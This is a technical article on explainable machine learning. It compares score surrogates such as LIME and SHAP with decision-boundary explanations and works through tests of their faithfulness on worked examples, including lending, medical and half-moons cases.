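The only feature that matters for this case gets zero because its two effects cancel. An earlier paper, *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024), generalises the example so that the value for x2 can be arbitrarily large while x1 stays at zero. It also reports such failures in continuous models whose output can change only at a limited rate, so a smooth score does not prevent them.

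All these results depend on how the 2026 paper defines "misleading". It calls a Shapley value misleading if it is zero for a relevant feature or non-zero for an irrelevant one. But SHAP was built to divide the difference between a prediction and an average, which doesn't require its values to track relevance. The critics' own remedy supports this reading because it in effect keeps Shapley's formula and changes the target from an average score to a guaranteed prediction. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the characteristic function, the rule that gives each set of features a value. SHAP's rule uses the average output when those features are fixed. The replacement assigns 1 to a set that is sufficient to guarantee the prediction and 0 to any other.

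The new target still can't settle a ranking reversal like the one in the bank's curved classifier. The applicant would be approved with an income above 2.36 if savings stayed at 0.2, or with savings above 1.18 if income stayed at 1. Neither feature alone guarantees the denial, so both are relevant and each gets a corrected value of 0.5. The surrogate ranks income first and the boundary explanation ranks savings first, but the logical measure ties them. Relevance doesn't measure how far a feature would have to move to change the decision, which a boundary explanation is meant to show.

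It also takes a lot of computation. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, so no measure that always respects relevance can be computed efficiently in general. For complex models, the critics' tool, nuSHAP, checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, so a feature can appear irrelevant just because the sample contains no counterexample.

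Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a 0-to-1 measure of overlap that concentrates on the first few features. The average overlap was 0 on handwritten digit images and 0.84 on the iris flower data. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the iris result. The comparison measures how much the two definitions of importance differ, but can't show which one a particular reader needs.

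### Reasons to explain the score

Some systems never reduce the score to a yes or no. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe a firm that multiplies a customer's probability of buying by the expected size of the purchase, then ranks customers by expected profit. They also note that a lender may accept a risky borrower who pays a high interest rate. In such cases, the analyst must first find out which number the organisation acts on. Explaining only the purchase probability would miss features that matter because they predict how much a customer spends.

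A ranking also ends in a decision, since somebody gets the offer and somebody doesn't, but the boundary then depends on who else is in the list. In another of their case studies, a simulated firm uses people's Facebook Likes to predict who is over 50 and sends a promotion to the 1% with the highest probabilities. The cutoff was 41.1% in that sample and would be different in another, even though a given person's score would stay the same.

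Thresholds also move when an organisation changes its policy. If the boundary is curved, moving the threshold can change the ranking of features as well as the distance to the boundary. The table shows this effect for the denied applicant under the bank's curved classifier, whose slopes at x0 are 1 for income and 0.4 for savings whatever the threshold.

| Repayment probability needed for approval | Nearest boundary point (income, savings) | Slope for savings there (income = 1) | Ranked first |
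|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 1.25, 0.39 | 0.79 | income |
| 50% | 1.40, 1.00 | 2.00 | savings |
| 80% | 1.43, 1.53 | 3.07 | savings |

The bank refuses the applicant in all three cases, but the boundary explanation gives two different answers. The threshold in force at the time is the right one for explaining why the bank refused this person. Advice about a future application is less certain, so the analyst should repeat the calculation for other thresholds the bank might adopt.

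Another reason to explain the score is that the nearest decision boundary may be far away or in a region without data. If a patient's estimated risk is 2%, the predicted class might change only if several measurements took values that no patient has ever had. The direction of the boundary there has little to do with the patient's present condition, while the slope of the score at least describes how the estimated risk responds to small changes in that condition.

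LIME and Kernel SHAP also rely on unrealistic samples, so the absence of data is a problem for them as well as for boundary explanations. A large distance to the boundary can also be informative, because it means that no modest change would have altered the decision.

### Importance, counterfactuals and prototypes

Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, propose using each method for a different purpose. Feature importance identifies the features that matter for the model's predictions, a step they compare to choosing the axes of a graph. Counterfactuals locate the decision boundary. Prototypes, which are representative cases or typical combinations of feature values, show where the data are. Karolczak and Stefanowski warn that a counterfactual chosen only for being close can describe something impossible, such as a ten-year-old with a PhD.

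The division is sensible, and it makes the check for real data a separate task. But the paper is an argument without experiments, and its categories don't settle conflicts between surrogate and boundary explanations. A normal vector is a set of feature weights read from the boundary, so it belongs under two of the three headings. The paper also excludes surrogate-based explanations, on the grounds that they don't expose the model's own geometry, yet it counts LIME among the importance methods. An analyst with two conflicting importance rankings would still have to decide whether the axes should describe the score or the decision.

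### Faithful to the model or true of the world

Explanations of the score and of the decision both describe the classifier. They don't identify what makes people repay loans or develop a disease. Fernández-Loría and colleagues make this distinction for their own method, in which a counterfactual identifies the inputs that caused the system's decision. Those inputs need not cause anything outside the system.

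Suppose an applicant borrows from a relative to raise the savings shown on the form. The bank's classifier may now approve the loan, as the boundary explanation implied, but the applicant is no more likely to repay it. Similarly, the two explanations of the heart disease patient's prediction can disagree without either being evidence about what causes heart disease. Medical knowledge can help identify false patterns a classifier has learned, but it can't show that an explanation is unfaithful, because a faithful explanation of a bad classifier will look medically wrong.

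Shapley values can blur this distinction, depending on whether the method draws values for missing features from similar cases or independently of the known features. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the first approach observational and the second interventional. For a linear model, a feature's interventional value is its weight times its difference from the average, so a feature with zero weight gets a value of zero.

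The bank's linear classifier, 2 × income + savings − 4.2, gives zero weight to an added column for membership of one of two equally large groups. Group A has an average income of 1.0 and group B 1.4, while savings are unrelated to income or group membership. For a member of group A with an income of 1, the interventional values are 0 for group membership and −0.4 for income. The observational values are −0.2 for each.

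The observational figure is −0.2 because learning that someone is in group A lowers the expected score by 0.4 if their income is still unknown, and averaging over the orders in which the features become known halves this. The interventional version correctly shows that the classifier does not use group membership. The observational version also reflects the tendency in the data for members of group A to get lower scores.

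### The target for four common uses

A refused applicant usually needs an explanation of the decision at the threshold the bank applied. The search for changes that would lead to approval should include only those the applicant can make. Fernández-Loría and colleagues enforce this by assigning a penalty for changing each feature, with an infinite penalty for features such as gender. The explanation should list every small set of changes that would lead to approval and how large those changes must be. It is prudent to suggest aiming somewhat past the boundary in case the threshold rises.

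The explanation also depends on the reference values. One Lending Club applicant asked for $28,000, which was $16,122 above average, so one explanation of the refusal was the size of the loan. But Fernández-Loría and colleagues also used a regression, based on applicants the system would approve, to predict each feature's value from the applicant's other features. The loan was only $123 larger than predicted, and with predicted values as the reference, the only explanation was an income $32,568 lower than predicted. They suggest using predicted values for applicants and averages for managers or investors. An applicant who would be content with a smaller loan might still find the first explanation more useful, so it seems best to ask applicants whether they would be.

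Hospital staff may use a risk score to decide which patients to see first. This use involves no fixed boundary, so the explanation should target the score. If a nurse asks why one patient is ahead of another, the second patient is a natural reference for Shapley values, which then divide the difference between the two scores among the features. If the same system also sounds an alarm above a certain risk, an explanation of why it went off should target the decision, so one classifier can need both kinds of explanation.

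For debugging, the choice depends on the fault. When a classifier puts a case in the wrong class, the nearby boundary shows which feature changes would have corrected it. When the class is right but the confidence is implausible, the developer needs to examine the score. Computing both explanations is useful in either case, because a feature whose sign differs between them may mainly change the classifier's confidence, as x1 does in the worked example. The developer can then check whether the data justify that effect.

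The target of a fairness audit should depend on the harm the auditor is looking for. If the concern is who gets a loan, the target is the decision, and the auditor can start by changing only group membership and counting how many decisions change. If the concern is the interest rate people pay, the target is whatever score sets the rate. Changing group membership isn't a sufficient test for either target. In the bank's linear example, changing the group column would never alter a decision or a score, and a faithful explanation would give it no weight, but the bank would still refuse more people from group A because their incomes are lower. The auditor has to compare approval rates between the groups to find this disparity.

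## Tests that show which explanation is faithful

Once the analyst has chosen a target, each explanation implies predictions about the classifier that can be checked by querying it. The classifier from the worked example is useful for trying out the checks because we know its boundary exactly. Its score is f = (x1 + 2x2 − 2) × exp(3x1), and at the explained point x0 = (0, 0) the score is −2 and the class is negative. As linear models, the two explanations are

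surrogate: g = −2 − 5x1 + 2x2

boundary explanation: b = −2 + x1 + 2x2

Both features are in standard deviations.

### Boundary-distance test

This test measures how far one has to move from x0, in the direction an explanation gives, before the decision changes. For a case in the negative class and an explanation with weights β, the distance is

the smallest t > 0 at which x0 + t × β/‖β‖ is in the positive class

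For a case in the positive class, the analyst moves in the opposite direction. The target is the nearest decision boundary, and the shortest distance to it in any direction is the distance from x0 to xb.

Moving along (1, 2) changes the decision after 0.89 units, the shortest distance that can change it. Moving along (−5, 2) never changes it, because every step slightly lowers x1 + 2x2. Moving the opposite way reaches the boundary, but only at (10, −4), 10.8 units away.

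On a straight boundary, the distance to the boundary along an explanation's direction equals the shortest distance divided by the cosine of the angle between that direction and the normal vector. Cosines change slowly at small angles, so small errors in direction barely change the distance. For example, the direction (1.2, 1) wrongly ranks x1 first, yet it reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.98, only 9% more than the shortest distance. A large gap between two explanations' distances is therefore good evidence that one direction is wrong, but the test can't show which feature should rank first when the distances are close.

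The result also depends on units. If someone recorded x1 in units half as large, the surrogate's slopes would become (−2.5, 2) and the normal vector would become (0.5, 2). Moving in the surrogate's direction would then reach the boundary after 2.3 units, while the shortest path would be 0.97 units.

The software can record a distance for a direction that never reaches the boundary. DBA-TAB bisects a line that ends 0.1 beyond the distance to xb. If both ends of that line are in the same class and the bisection doesn't check for this, it can settle on the far end and record the distance to that point, which is 0.99 for the direction (−5, 2). The analyst should check the class at the far end, count the failures separately, and summarise the remaining distances.

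Vlassopoulos and colleagues compare DBA-TAB with LIME by this distance, but the test is partly circular because only DBA-TAB uses the distance to tune its sampling radius. Tuning the width of the surrogate's samples in the same way would give a standard deviation of about 0.82. The surrogate would then tie with the boundary explanation at 0.89, but it would give x1 a positive sign, which is wrong for the score at x0.

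Fixing DBA-TAB's radius in advance, or reporting the distance for every radius tried, would make the comparison fairer. When the true boundary is known, the analyst can also compare each explanation with the true normal vector, which neither method uses for tuning.

### Single-feature sweep

In a sweep, the analyst varies one feature, holds the others at their values in x0, and records both the score and the decision, so a single sweep can check both targets. The table shows the sweep of x1 with x2 fixed at 0.

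| x1 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.15 | negative |
| 0 (x0) | −2 | negative |
| 1 | −20.1 | negative |
| 1.67 | −49.5 (lowest) | negative |
| 1.9 | −29.9 | negative |
| 2.1 | 54.5 | positive |

Raising x1 lowers the score until x1 reaches 1.67, as the surrogate's negative sign suggests. The score then climbs steeply and the decision changes at x1 = 2, as the boundary explanation predicts. Each explanation is accurate for its own target. As x2 increases, the score rises in a straight line with slope 2 and crosses zero at x2 = 1, so both explanations are accurate for x2.

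Log-odds suit this plot better than probabilities, because the probability curve would look flat at zero over most of the range from 1 to 2, which would hide the turn at 1.67.

The two crossings are at 2 and 1, so x2 needs the smaller change and ranks first. On a straight boundary, the distance to each crossing is inversely proportional to the feature's weight in the normal vector, so this ranking matches the boundary explanation's. The two rankings may differ if the boundary is curved, because the crossings can lie far from xb.

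Sweeps miss effects that require two features to change together. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a credit penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, improving only one leaves the penalty in place, so a sweep gives neither factor any importance.

But a sweep can also reveal an effect that Shapley values obscure. In another of their examples, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values divide the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the high credit use would remove the full 4.

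### CLEAR's counterfactual error

White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, turn the sweep into a numerical test. It is part of their method CLEAR (Counterfactual Local Explanations via Regression), but it works for any explanation that includes an intercept. For each feature, a sweep finds the change that flips the class. The analyst then solves the explanation's equation for the change it predicts and calculates

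error = |predicted change − actual change|

The summary measure is the share of features whose error is below a threshold, usually 0.25. It leaves out features whose crossing lies outside the range of the training data.

In one CLEAR example, a neural network gives a patient a 72% probability of diabetes. The patient's glucose is 0.24 on a standardised scale and would have to fall to −1.08 to change the prediction. CLEAR's regression estimates that the change would happen at −0.72, an error of 0.37 when calculated from unrounded values. The errors for body mass index and age are 0.17 and 0.18, so the explanation passes on two of the three features.

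In the worked example, setting the surrogate to zero with x2 = 0 gives a crossing at x1 = −0.4. The true crossing is at 2, so the error is 2.4 and the predicted crossing is in the wrong direction. For x2, the surrogate correctly predicts a crossing at 1. The boundary explanation has no error for either feature. But if the training data for x1 stopped at 1.8, the test would leave out x1 and the surrogate would also have no error.

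The test can also reject a surrogate that ranks the features correctly, because it extrapolates from x0 to the boundary. A tight fit to the probability has slopes of −0.525 and 0.21, in the same ratio as before, but it puts the crossing for x2 at 1.81 instead of 1 because the probability changes more slowly near 12% than near one half. A surrogate may also have the wrong value at x0. When White and d'Avila Garcez explained a random forest trained on iris flowers, LIME's value differed from the forest's probability by more than 0.4 in about 20% of explanations. CLEAR avoids this by forcing its regression to match the model's probability at x0.

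White and d'Avila Garcez anticipate the objection that the test is unfair to LIME, which wasn't designed to predict boundary crossings. They reply that a satisfactory explanation has to show how changing the features would have changed the outcome. That justifies the test for someone who wants to understand the decision, but it doesn't show that LIME describes the model's score badly.

CLEAR's test can also be circular. An optional step adds the true crossings to the regression data, with ten times the weight of an ordinary sample, and the test then measures how well the regression predicts those same crossings. White and d'Avila Garcez also report results without this step, and these are the ones to use when comparing CLEAR with LIME.

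### Local fidelity

Laugel and colleagues test whether an explanation's linear model assigns the same classes as the classifier in a neighbourhood of x0:

local fidelity = accuracy of the explanation's classes on points drawn uniformly from a ball around x0

The ball's radius is a percentage of the distance from x0 to the farthest case in the dataset. The test checks classes near x0, so it gives information about the boundary only if the ball is large enough to reach it.

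The surrogate's dividing line, where g = 0, lies 0.37 from x0. In any ball around x0 with a smaller radius, both explanations correctly label every point negative, so the test can't distinguish them. The table gives results for three radii in the worked example, along with results for a model that always predicts "negative".

| Radius around x0 | Surrogate | Boundary explanation | Always negative |
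|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 71% | 100% | 98% |

At a radius of 0.5, the surrogate does worse than the boundary explanation, but the true boundary is still outside the ball, and the boundary explanation does no better than a model that uses no features. Khadka and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with a surrogate that reproduces every label around a case far from the boundary but gets the boundary's direction wrong.

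Laugel and colleagues suggest AUC as the accuracy measure. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive point above a random negative one, so it is undefined when the ball contains only one class. This is useful because an undefined result shows that the ball doesn't reach the boundary.

Centring the ball on xb tests a boundary explanation better. In a ball of radius 0.3 around xb = (0.4, 0.8), the boundary explanation classifies every point correctly, while the surrogate still labels every point negative and scores 50%. If an explanation has no intercept, the analyst can draw its dividing line through xb. On a straight boundary, its accuracy is then 1 − θ/180°, where θ is the angle between the explanation's weight vector and the boundary's normal vector. The surrogate's angle is 95°, which gives 47%.

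The points must be newly sampled, because a boundary explanation was usually fitted to samples from this region. The test also doesn't check whether xb is the nearest boundary crossing. An explanation can be perfectly accurate around a more distant crossing, so the analyst should combine this test with the boundary-distance test.

### Weighted R² on the score

To judge an explanation of the score, the analyst compares its predictions with the classifier's scores on samples around x0:

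R² = 1 − Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² / Σ w(z) × (f(z) − f̄)²

Here w(z) is a sample's weight and f̄ is the weighted average score. A model that predicts every score exactly gets 100%, and one that always predicts the average gets 0%.

For samples with a standard deviation of 0.1 around x0, a linear surrogate fitted to the log-odds reaches 96%. The direction (1, 2) reaches only 0.6%, even with the best scale and intercept, and that scale is negative. The boundary explanation therefore describes the score at x0 very poorly.

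A high R² doesn't mean that every coefficient is right. Leaving x2 out of the surrogate would still give an R² of 83%, because x1 accounts for most of the variation. A high R² also doesn't guarantee accuracy at the boundary. In one of White and d'Avila Garcez's experiments with census data, CLEAR's regressions had an average adjusted R² of 97% and classified 98% of cases correctly, but only 59% of their predicted boundary crossings were within 0.25 of the true ones.

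A surrogate with a low R² can also give a good direction toward the boundary. When Vlassopoulos and colleagues tested photographs of celebrities, a LIME-based method had an R² of only 33% but reached the boundary almost as quickly as their own method. They suggest that its surrogate may have approximated the boundary reasonably well without matching the model's probabilities.

### Why accuracy and R² can't be compared

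Studies often report a boundary explanation's accuracy on its own samples next to a surrogate's R² on different samples. Accuracy and R² measure different things, even when both are percentages. If we fit the surrogate in the worked example to samples with a standard deviation of 0.5, its R² is 23%, but its accuracy on the same samples is about 76%. Because one model can produce both figures on the same points, a gap of that size between two methods wouldn't show that either is better. An accuracy of 76% is also unimpressive here, since always answering "negative" would be right 96% of the time.

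The R² scores of two methods aren't directly comparable if they're computed on different samples. Khadka and colleagues test each method on points from its own neighbourhood, and ABLE's points lie within 0.2 of x0. In the worked example, reducing the samples' standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the surrogate's R² from 23% to 96% with the same classifier and method. Part of ABLE's advantage may therefore come from an easier test.

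Vlassopoulos and colleagues recognise the problem and argue that it makes no sense to judge one method's fit on another's samples. That is right if the question is whether each method did its own job. But to decide which explanation describes a stated target, the analyst needs one set of points for that target and has to score both explanations on it:

| Target and test | Surrogate | Boundary explanation |
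|---|---|---|
| Score: R² on samples around x0 (standard deviation 0.1) | 96% | 0.6% |
| Boundary: accuracy in a ball around xb (radius 0.3) | 50% | 100% |

Comparisons are valid within a row. Neither row shows which target the reader needs.

### Changing the score but no decision

This test identifies the target that an explanation actually describes, which is useful when a method's documentation is vague. The analyst multiplies the classifier's score by exp(c × x1), where c is any number, and recomputes the explanation. As in the worked example, this changes no decision if the threshold is zero. (For a probability with a threshold of one half, subtract one half first.)

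At x0, the slope for x1 should change by c times the score, which is −2c. With c = 1, a tightly fitted surrogate's weight for x1 goes from −5 to −7. With c = −3, the weight becomes 1, and the surrogate matches the normal vector. An explanation fitted only to classes, such as DBA-TAB's, doesn't change if the random seed stays the same.

Explanations from boundary methods that use the score in their search may still change. With the original score, ABLE's FGSM attack lowers x1 and raises x2 by the same amount, so it crosses the boundary at (−2, 2). With c = −3, it raises both features and crosses at (0.67, 0.67). The normal vector is the same at both points because this boundary is straight, but on a curved boundary the explanation could change even though every decision stays the same.

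The opposite test is to move the threshold, which changes the decisions without changing the score. A surrogate of the score should then stay the same, but a boundary explanation may change, as it did for the bank's curved classifier.

An explanation that ignores the classifier would pass any test that requires it to stay the same. A randomisation test can detect this. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses rank correlation to compare explanations of a trained image network with explanations of one with randomised weights. If the two sets of explanations are similar, they can't depend much on what the network has learned.

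### Repeating over seeds, widths and radii

The analyst should rerun both explanations with new random seeds. They should also try several kernel widths for the surrogate and several sampling radii for the boundary explanation, and count how often each feature keeps its sign and how often it keeps its rank.

Khadka and colleagues use the Jaccard index to compare the top five features before and after a small random change to x0. The index is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. It ignores order and signs, so it can miss both kinds of reversal. If the model has five or fewer features, both lists contain all of them and the index is always 1.

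In the worked example, the boundary explanation is the same at every radius because the boundary is straight. The table shows how the results of two of the tests change as the surrogate's samples spread out.

| Standard deviation of samples | Coefficient of x1, when that of x2 is 2 | R² on the surrogate's own samples | Distance to a changed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −4.91 | 96% | never |
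| 0.5 | −2.75 | 23% | 5.4 |
| 0.82 | 1.05 | 0.1% | 0.89 |
| 1.0 | 4.00 | 0.01% | 1.12 |

The surrogate that does best on the boundary-distance test explains almost none of the variation in the score. Rerunning it would also show that its coefficients are unstable. With 5,000 samples at this width, a few extreme scores dominate the fit, and the random error in the coefficients is about as large as the coefficients themselves.

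A stable explanation can still be wrong. Pereira and colleagues compared LIME and Kernel SHAP on models with F1 scores (a measure of predictive performance) of 90% to 95%, using cases that all the models in their study classified correctly. When they made small changes to the input, LIME's explanations changed by 0.18 on average and Kernel SHAP's by 1.36. But LIME scored only 0.13 on the Faithfulness Estimate, compared with 0.28 for Kernel SHAP. This metric measures how well a feature's importance tracks the change in the prediction when that feature is altered. They used a kernel width of 0.1 and 200 samples for LIME, so other settings might give a different result.

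### Deletion tests and other faithfulness metrics

Many studies use a deletion test. It replaces the features one by one, starting with the most important, and records the predicted probability of the original class after each step. A faithful ranking should make the probability fall quickly, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. An insertion test starts with all the features replaced and restores them in order of importance.

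The replacement values matter a great deal. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) draws them at random from a standard normal distribution, while other studies use zeros or averages. In the worked example, the surrogate's ranking replaces x1 first and the boundary explanation's replaces x2 first. Three choices of replacement values give the following average areas per step:

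| Replacement values (x1, x2) | Surrogate's ranking | Boundary explanation's ranking | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.72 | 0.47 | boundary |
| (−1, 0.5) | 0.62 | 0.72 | surrogate |
| (0.4, 0.8), the point xb | 0.84 | 0.64 | boundary |

A deletion test evaluates a ranking by how the score changes between x0 and the chosen replacement values. It doesn't directly measure the slope at x0 or the direction of the boundary.

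*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) found the same instability in practice. It applied the deletion test to more than 15 explanation methods for an image network, using over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement values.

They also proved that this happens for linear models. If the test replaces features with zeros, the best methods are those that multiply slopes by feature values, such as Gradient times input, or measure the effect of removing a feature, such as occlusion. If it adds uniform random noise to the features, the best are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. The first version of the test therefore favors methods that report contributions, while the second favors methods that report weights. A version that favors contributions is a poor choice for comparing a surrogate's slopes with a normal vector.

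Insertion tests gave more consistent rankings, but Picard and colleagues don't find this reassuring. About 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data, so methods scored well mostly by quickly making the image look normal again.

Metrics can also disagree within one study. For the same group of cases and models, Pereira and colleagues also measured Selectivity, a deletion test where lower is better. LIME did slightly better than Kernel SHAP on Selectivity (0.54 versus 0.57), but Kernel SHAP did better on the Faithfulness Estimate. Feature Ablation, which scores a feature by replacing it and measuring the change in the prediction, got a Faithfulness Estimate of 0.82. Pereira and colleagues suspect that such values are high because the method and the metric use much the same procedure. DBA-TAB's evaluation has the same kind of circularity.

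An explanation may appear faithful when tested on the size of effects but not when tested on their sign. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) intervened on 116 internal features of a language model. SHAP values for a linear classifier trained on those features correlated moderately with the size of each feature's effect (0.26) but not with its direction (−0.05). The classifier's weights correlated with direction (0.41). A ranking reversal and a sign reversal may therefore need separate tests.

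Shanklin and colleagues explain why the metrics conflict by rewriting eight of them in a common form. This shows that the metrics differ in how they interpret an explanation, which comparison inputs they use, and how they combine the results. Some test whether importances predict changes in the score, some whether altering the important features changes it, and some whether those features alone keep it high. Three of the metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

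One of the three is infidelity, the average squared error when an explanation's weights φ predict the change in the score caused by a change I in the features:

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [f(x0) − f(x0 − I)])²

Here too, the choice of comparison inputs can change which explanation scores better. In the worked example, small random changes with a standard deviation of 0.1 give a score of 0.016 for the surrogate and 0.39 for the boundary explanation, where lower is better. A single comparison with the point (1, 1) gives 629 for the surrogate and 364 for the boundary explanation, which reverses the ranking.

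All eight metrics in their framework measure the classifier's behaviour through a score, so a good result isn't direct evidence that an explanation describes the decision boundary. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the intended use has to justify the choice of metric. Their example is the notice in which American lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The official guidance suggests comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, and Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the decision boundary. A procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo allows such a reference, but its published example uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature.

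It is better to choose the test before seeing the results, because an analyst who tries several metrics or replacement values and reports only one can probably find support for either explanation.

### From results to a verdict

No standard cutoff separates a high R² or accuracy from a low one, but a useful minimum is to score better than a model that ignores every feature, tested on the same points. Repeat runs with different seeds come first, because a ranking that changes between seeds can't show which explanation is faithful. In the table, "short route" means a distance close to the smallest that any method has found.

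| Surrogate | Boundary explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking changes between seeds | Or its ranking does | No verdict yet; use more samples |
| High R² around x0; long route, or never reaches the boundary | Short route and high accuracy around xb; low R² around x0 | Both faithful, to different targets |
| High R² around x0; short route | High R² around x0; short route | Both nearly faithful to both targets; check for a near-tie between features or a mismatch in settings |
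| High R² around x0 | Longer route than another method found, or low accuracy around xb | Only the surrogate is faithful; search for xb again |
| Low R² at every width | Short route and high accuracy around xb | Only the boundary explanation is faithful |
| Low R² around x0, but a short route | Short route and high accuracy around xb | The surrogate matches the boundary at this width but doesn't describe the score |
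| Low R² around x0; long route | Long route or low accuracy around xb | Neither |

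## Tests on synthetic data with a known boundary

A researcher using synthetic data can write the decision boundary down in advance or, if there are only two features, plot it and see whether an explanation points at it. With real data, the researcher has to estimate the boundary's orientation near a case.

Having only two features also makes the problem easier than usual. Only one pair can swap ranks. More features would widen LIME's default kernel and slow a random search for xb. A method that works with two features may still fail with twenty, so a failure on this data is more informative than a success.

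### Half-moons and a random forest

A common test set is the half-moons data, two interlocking crescents of points with one class in each. The boundary curves between them, so its direction changes along its length.

Laugel and colleagues trained a random forest on part of a 1,000-point half-moons dataset (test AUC 0.93). They explained three points using LIME's default settings and drew the line where each surrogate predicts a probability of 0.5. The three lines had similar slopes, although the slope of the forest's boundary differed from point to point. Near one point, the boundary sloped downwards but LIME's line sloped upwards. The direction of the slope depends on whether the two feature weights have the same sign, so LIME must have given at least one feature the wrong sign for that part of the boundary.

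They then measured each method's local fidelity in a ball around the explained point:

| Method | Width or radius | Mean local fidelity (AUC) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, default | σ = 1.06 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| LIME, narrower kernel | σ = 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| LocalSurrogate | radius 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The narrower kernel removes most of the gap, and the remaining 0.01 is small compared with the variation between points. On these data, kernel width seems to matter much more than whether the samples centre on x0 or xb. But Laugel and colleagues tuned the narrower width to the dataset, so an arbitrary narrow width might do worse. The average also doesn't show errors in direction, as in the case where the narrower kernel only partly aligned the line with the boundary.

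The paper gives the ball's radius for the half-moons result as both 20% and 5% of the distance to the farthest point, so anyone repeating the test has to choose. At 5%, many balls would contain only one class, which leaves AUC undefined. Laugel and colleagues list balls too small to reach the boundary as an unsolved problem. A random forest's boundary is also stepped, with no single normal vector, so they had to judge the expected direction by eye.

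### Half-moons and a support vector machine

Vlassopoulos and colleagues used a smoother classifier in their Moons experiment. To repeat it:

1. Draw 1,000 points from scikit-learn's moons generator with noise 0.15. Use 600 for training and 400 for testing.
2. Standardise both features and train a support vector machine (SVM) with the kernel exp(−½‖x − x′‖²) and regularisation parameter C = 1.
3. Turn the SVM's outputs into probabilities for LIME by Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to them, with five-fold cross-validation.
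4. Run DBA-TAB with k = 500 lines, m = 500 samples and values of r from 0.2 to 5.
5. Run LIME with 500 samples drawn from a normal distribution with the training data's means and standard deviations. Use σ = 0.75√2 and no feature selection.
6. For every training point, measure how far each explanation's direction runs before the decision changes.

The SVM classified 98% of the test points correctly, and the scaled probabilities gave the same class as the original SVM for 99.8% of them. The average distance to a changed decision was 0.67 for DBA-TAB and 0.81 for LIME, which is 21% longer. If the boundary were straight, a path 21% longer than the shortest one would point about 34° away from the shortest path. That angle is only a rough guide because the moons boundary is curved and these distances are averages.

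Vlassopoulos and colleagues attribute the gap to LIME averaging over too large a region. The settings support this, because with this kernel and standardised features, the weighted samples are centred 36% of the way from x0 to the average point, with a standard deviation of 0.6. They also doubt that tuning σ would work in general, because the best width depends on how far x0 is from the boundary. But they didn't try a narrower kernel here, and on Laugel and colleagues' half-moons, a narrower kernel recovered most of the lost fidelity.

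Because DBA-TAB tunes r on the same distance, the angle to the true normal vector would be a fairer measure. The SVM's output is given by a smooth formula, so its gradient at xb gives that vector exactly. The paper reports this angle for a dataset with five features but not for Moons.

### Two known planes and no slope

Vlassopoulos and colleagues built that dataset, AIris, from artificial flowers. Each flower has five measurements, which vary independently and uniformly within fixed ranges. A flower belongs to class A if

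0.33 × (petal length + petal width + colour) < 0.5 and

0.33 × (petal length + petal width + sepal length) > 0.4

and to class B otherwise. The boundary therefore consists of parts of two flat planes, which we can call the colour plane and the sepal plane. Sepal width affects neither. In the main experiment the explanation methods work on pictures of the flowers. In the tabular version they get the five measurements, standardised, and explain the rule itself, with no trained classifier in between.

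The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when an explanation points exactly along a plane's normal vector and 0 when the two are at right angles. The averages over 50 test flowers were:

| | DBA-TAB | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the closest plane | 0.906 | 0.665 |
| Cosine similarity to the better-matching plane | 0.998 | 0.773 |
| Distance to a changed decision | 0.7 | 0.9 |

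A cosine of 0.665 corresponds to an angle of 48°, and one of 0.998 to less than 4°.

DBA-TAB's lower figure comes largely from the measure. For example, a flower with petal length 0.5, petal width 0.5, sepal length 0.4 and colour 0.8 is in class B because it is on the wrong side of the colour plane. In standardised units, it is 0.79 from the sepal plane and 0.98 from the colour plane. Crossing the sepal plane would only make it fail both conditions, so the nearest point where the class changes is on the colour plane. A perfect boundary explanation would therefore score at most 0.63 against the "closest" plane, which is the cosine between the two normal vectors. Vlassopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the closest plane doesn't always switch the class. Taking the better match avoids this error, but it can give a high score to an explanation that describes a plane irrelevant to the case.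 The right reference is the normal vector at the true xb.

The rule outputs only a class, so LIME received zeros and ones instead of probabilities. This makes the test more useful than the Moons experiment for finding out why LIME gets the boundary's direction wrong. A surrogate can make this error because the score around x0 slopes another way or because the surrogate averages several stretches of boundary. A zero-or-one output is flat on both sides of the boundary, which rules out the first cause, so LIME's error must come from where it samples and how it averages.

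For normally distributed samples, a linear fit returns the output's average slope. A zero-or-one output changes only at the boundary, so each plane of the boundary contributes its normal vector in proportion to how densely the weighted samples cover it. LIME therefore returns a blend of the normal vectors of AIris's two planes. If AIris had only one plane, LIME would recover its direction from any starting point, apart from sampling noise.

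For the flower above, with the experiment's LIME settings and a very large number of samples, the colour plane counts about twice as much as the sepal plane. The table shows the resulting weights, scaled so that colour has a weight of −1. A positive weight favours class A.

| Feature | Normal vector at xb | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | −1 | −1 |
| Petal width | −0.86 | −0.33 |
| Petal length | −0.57 | −0.22 |
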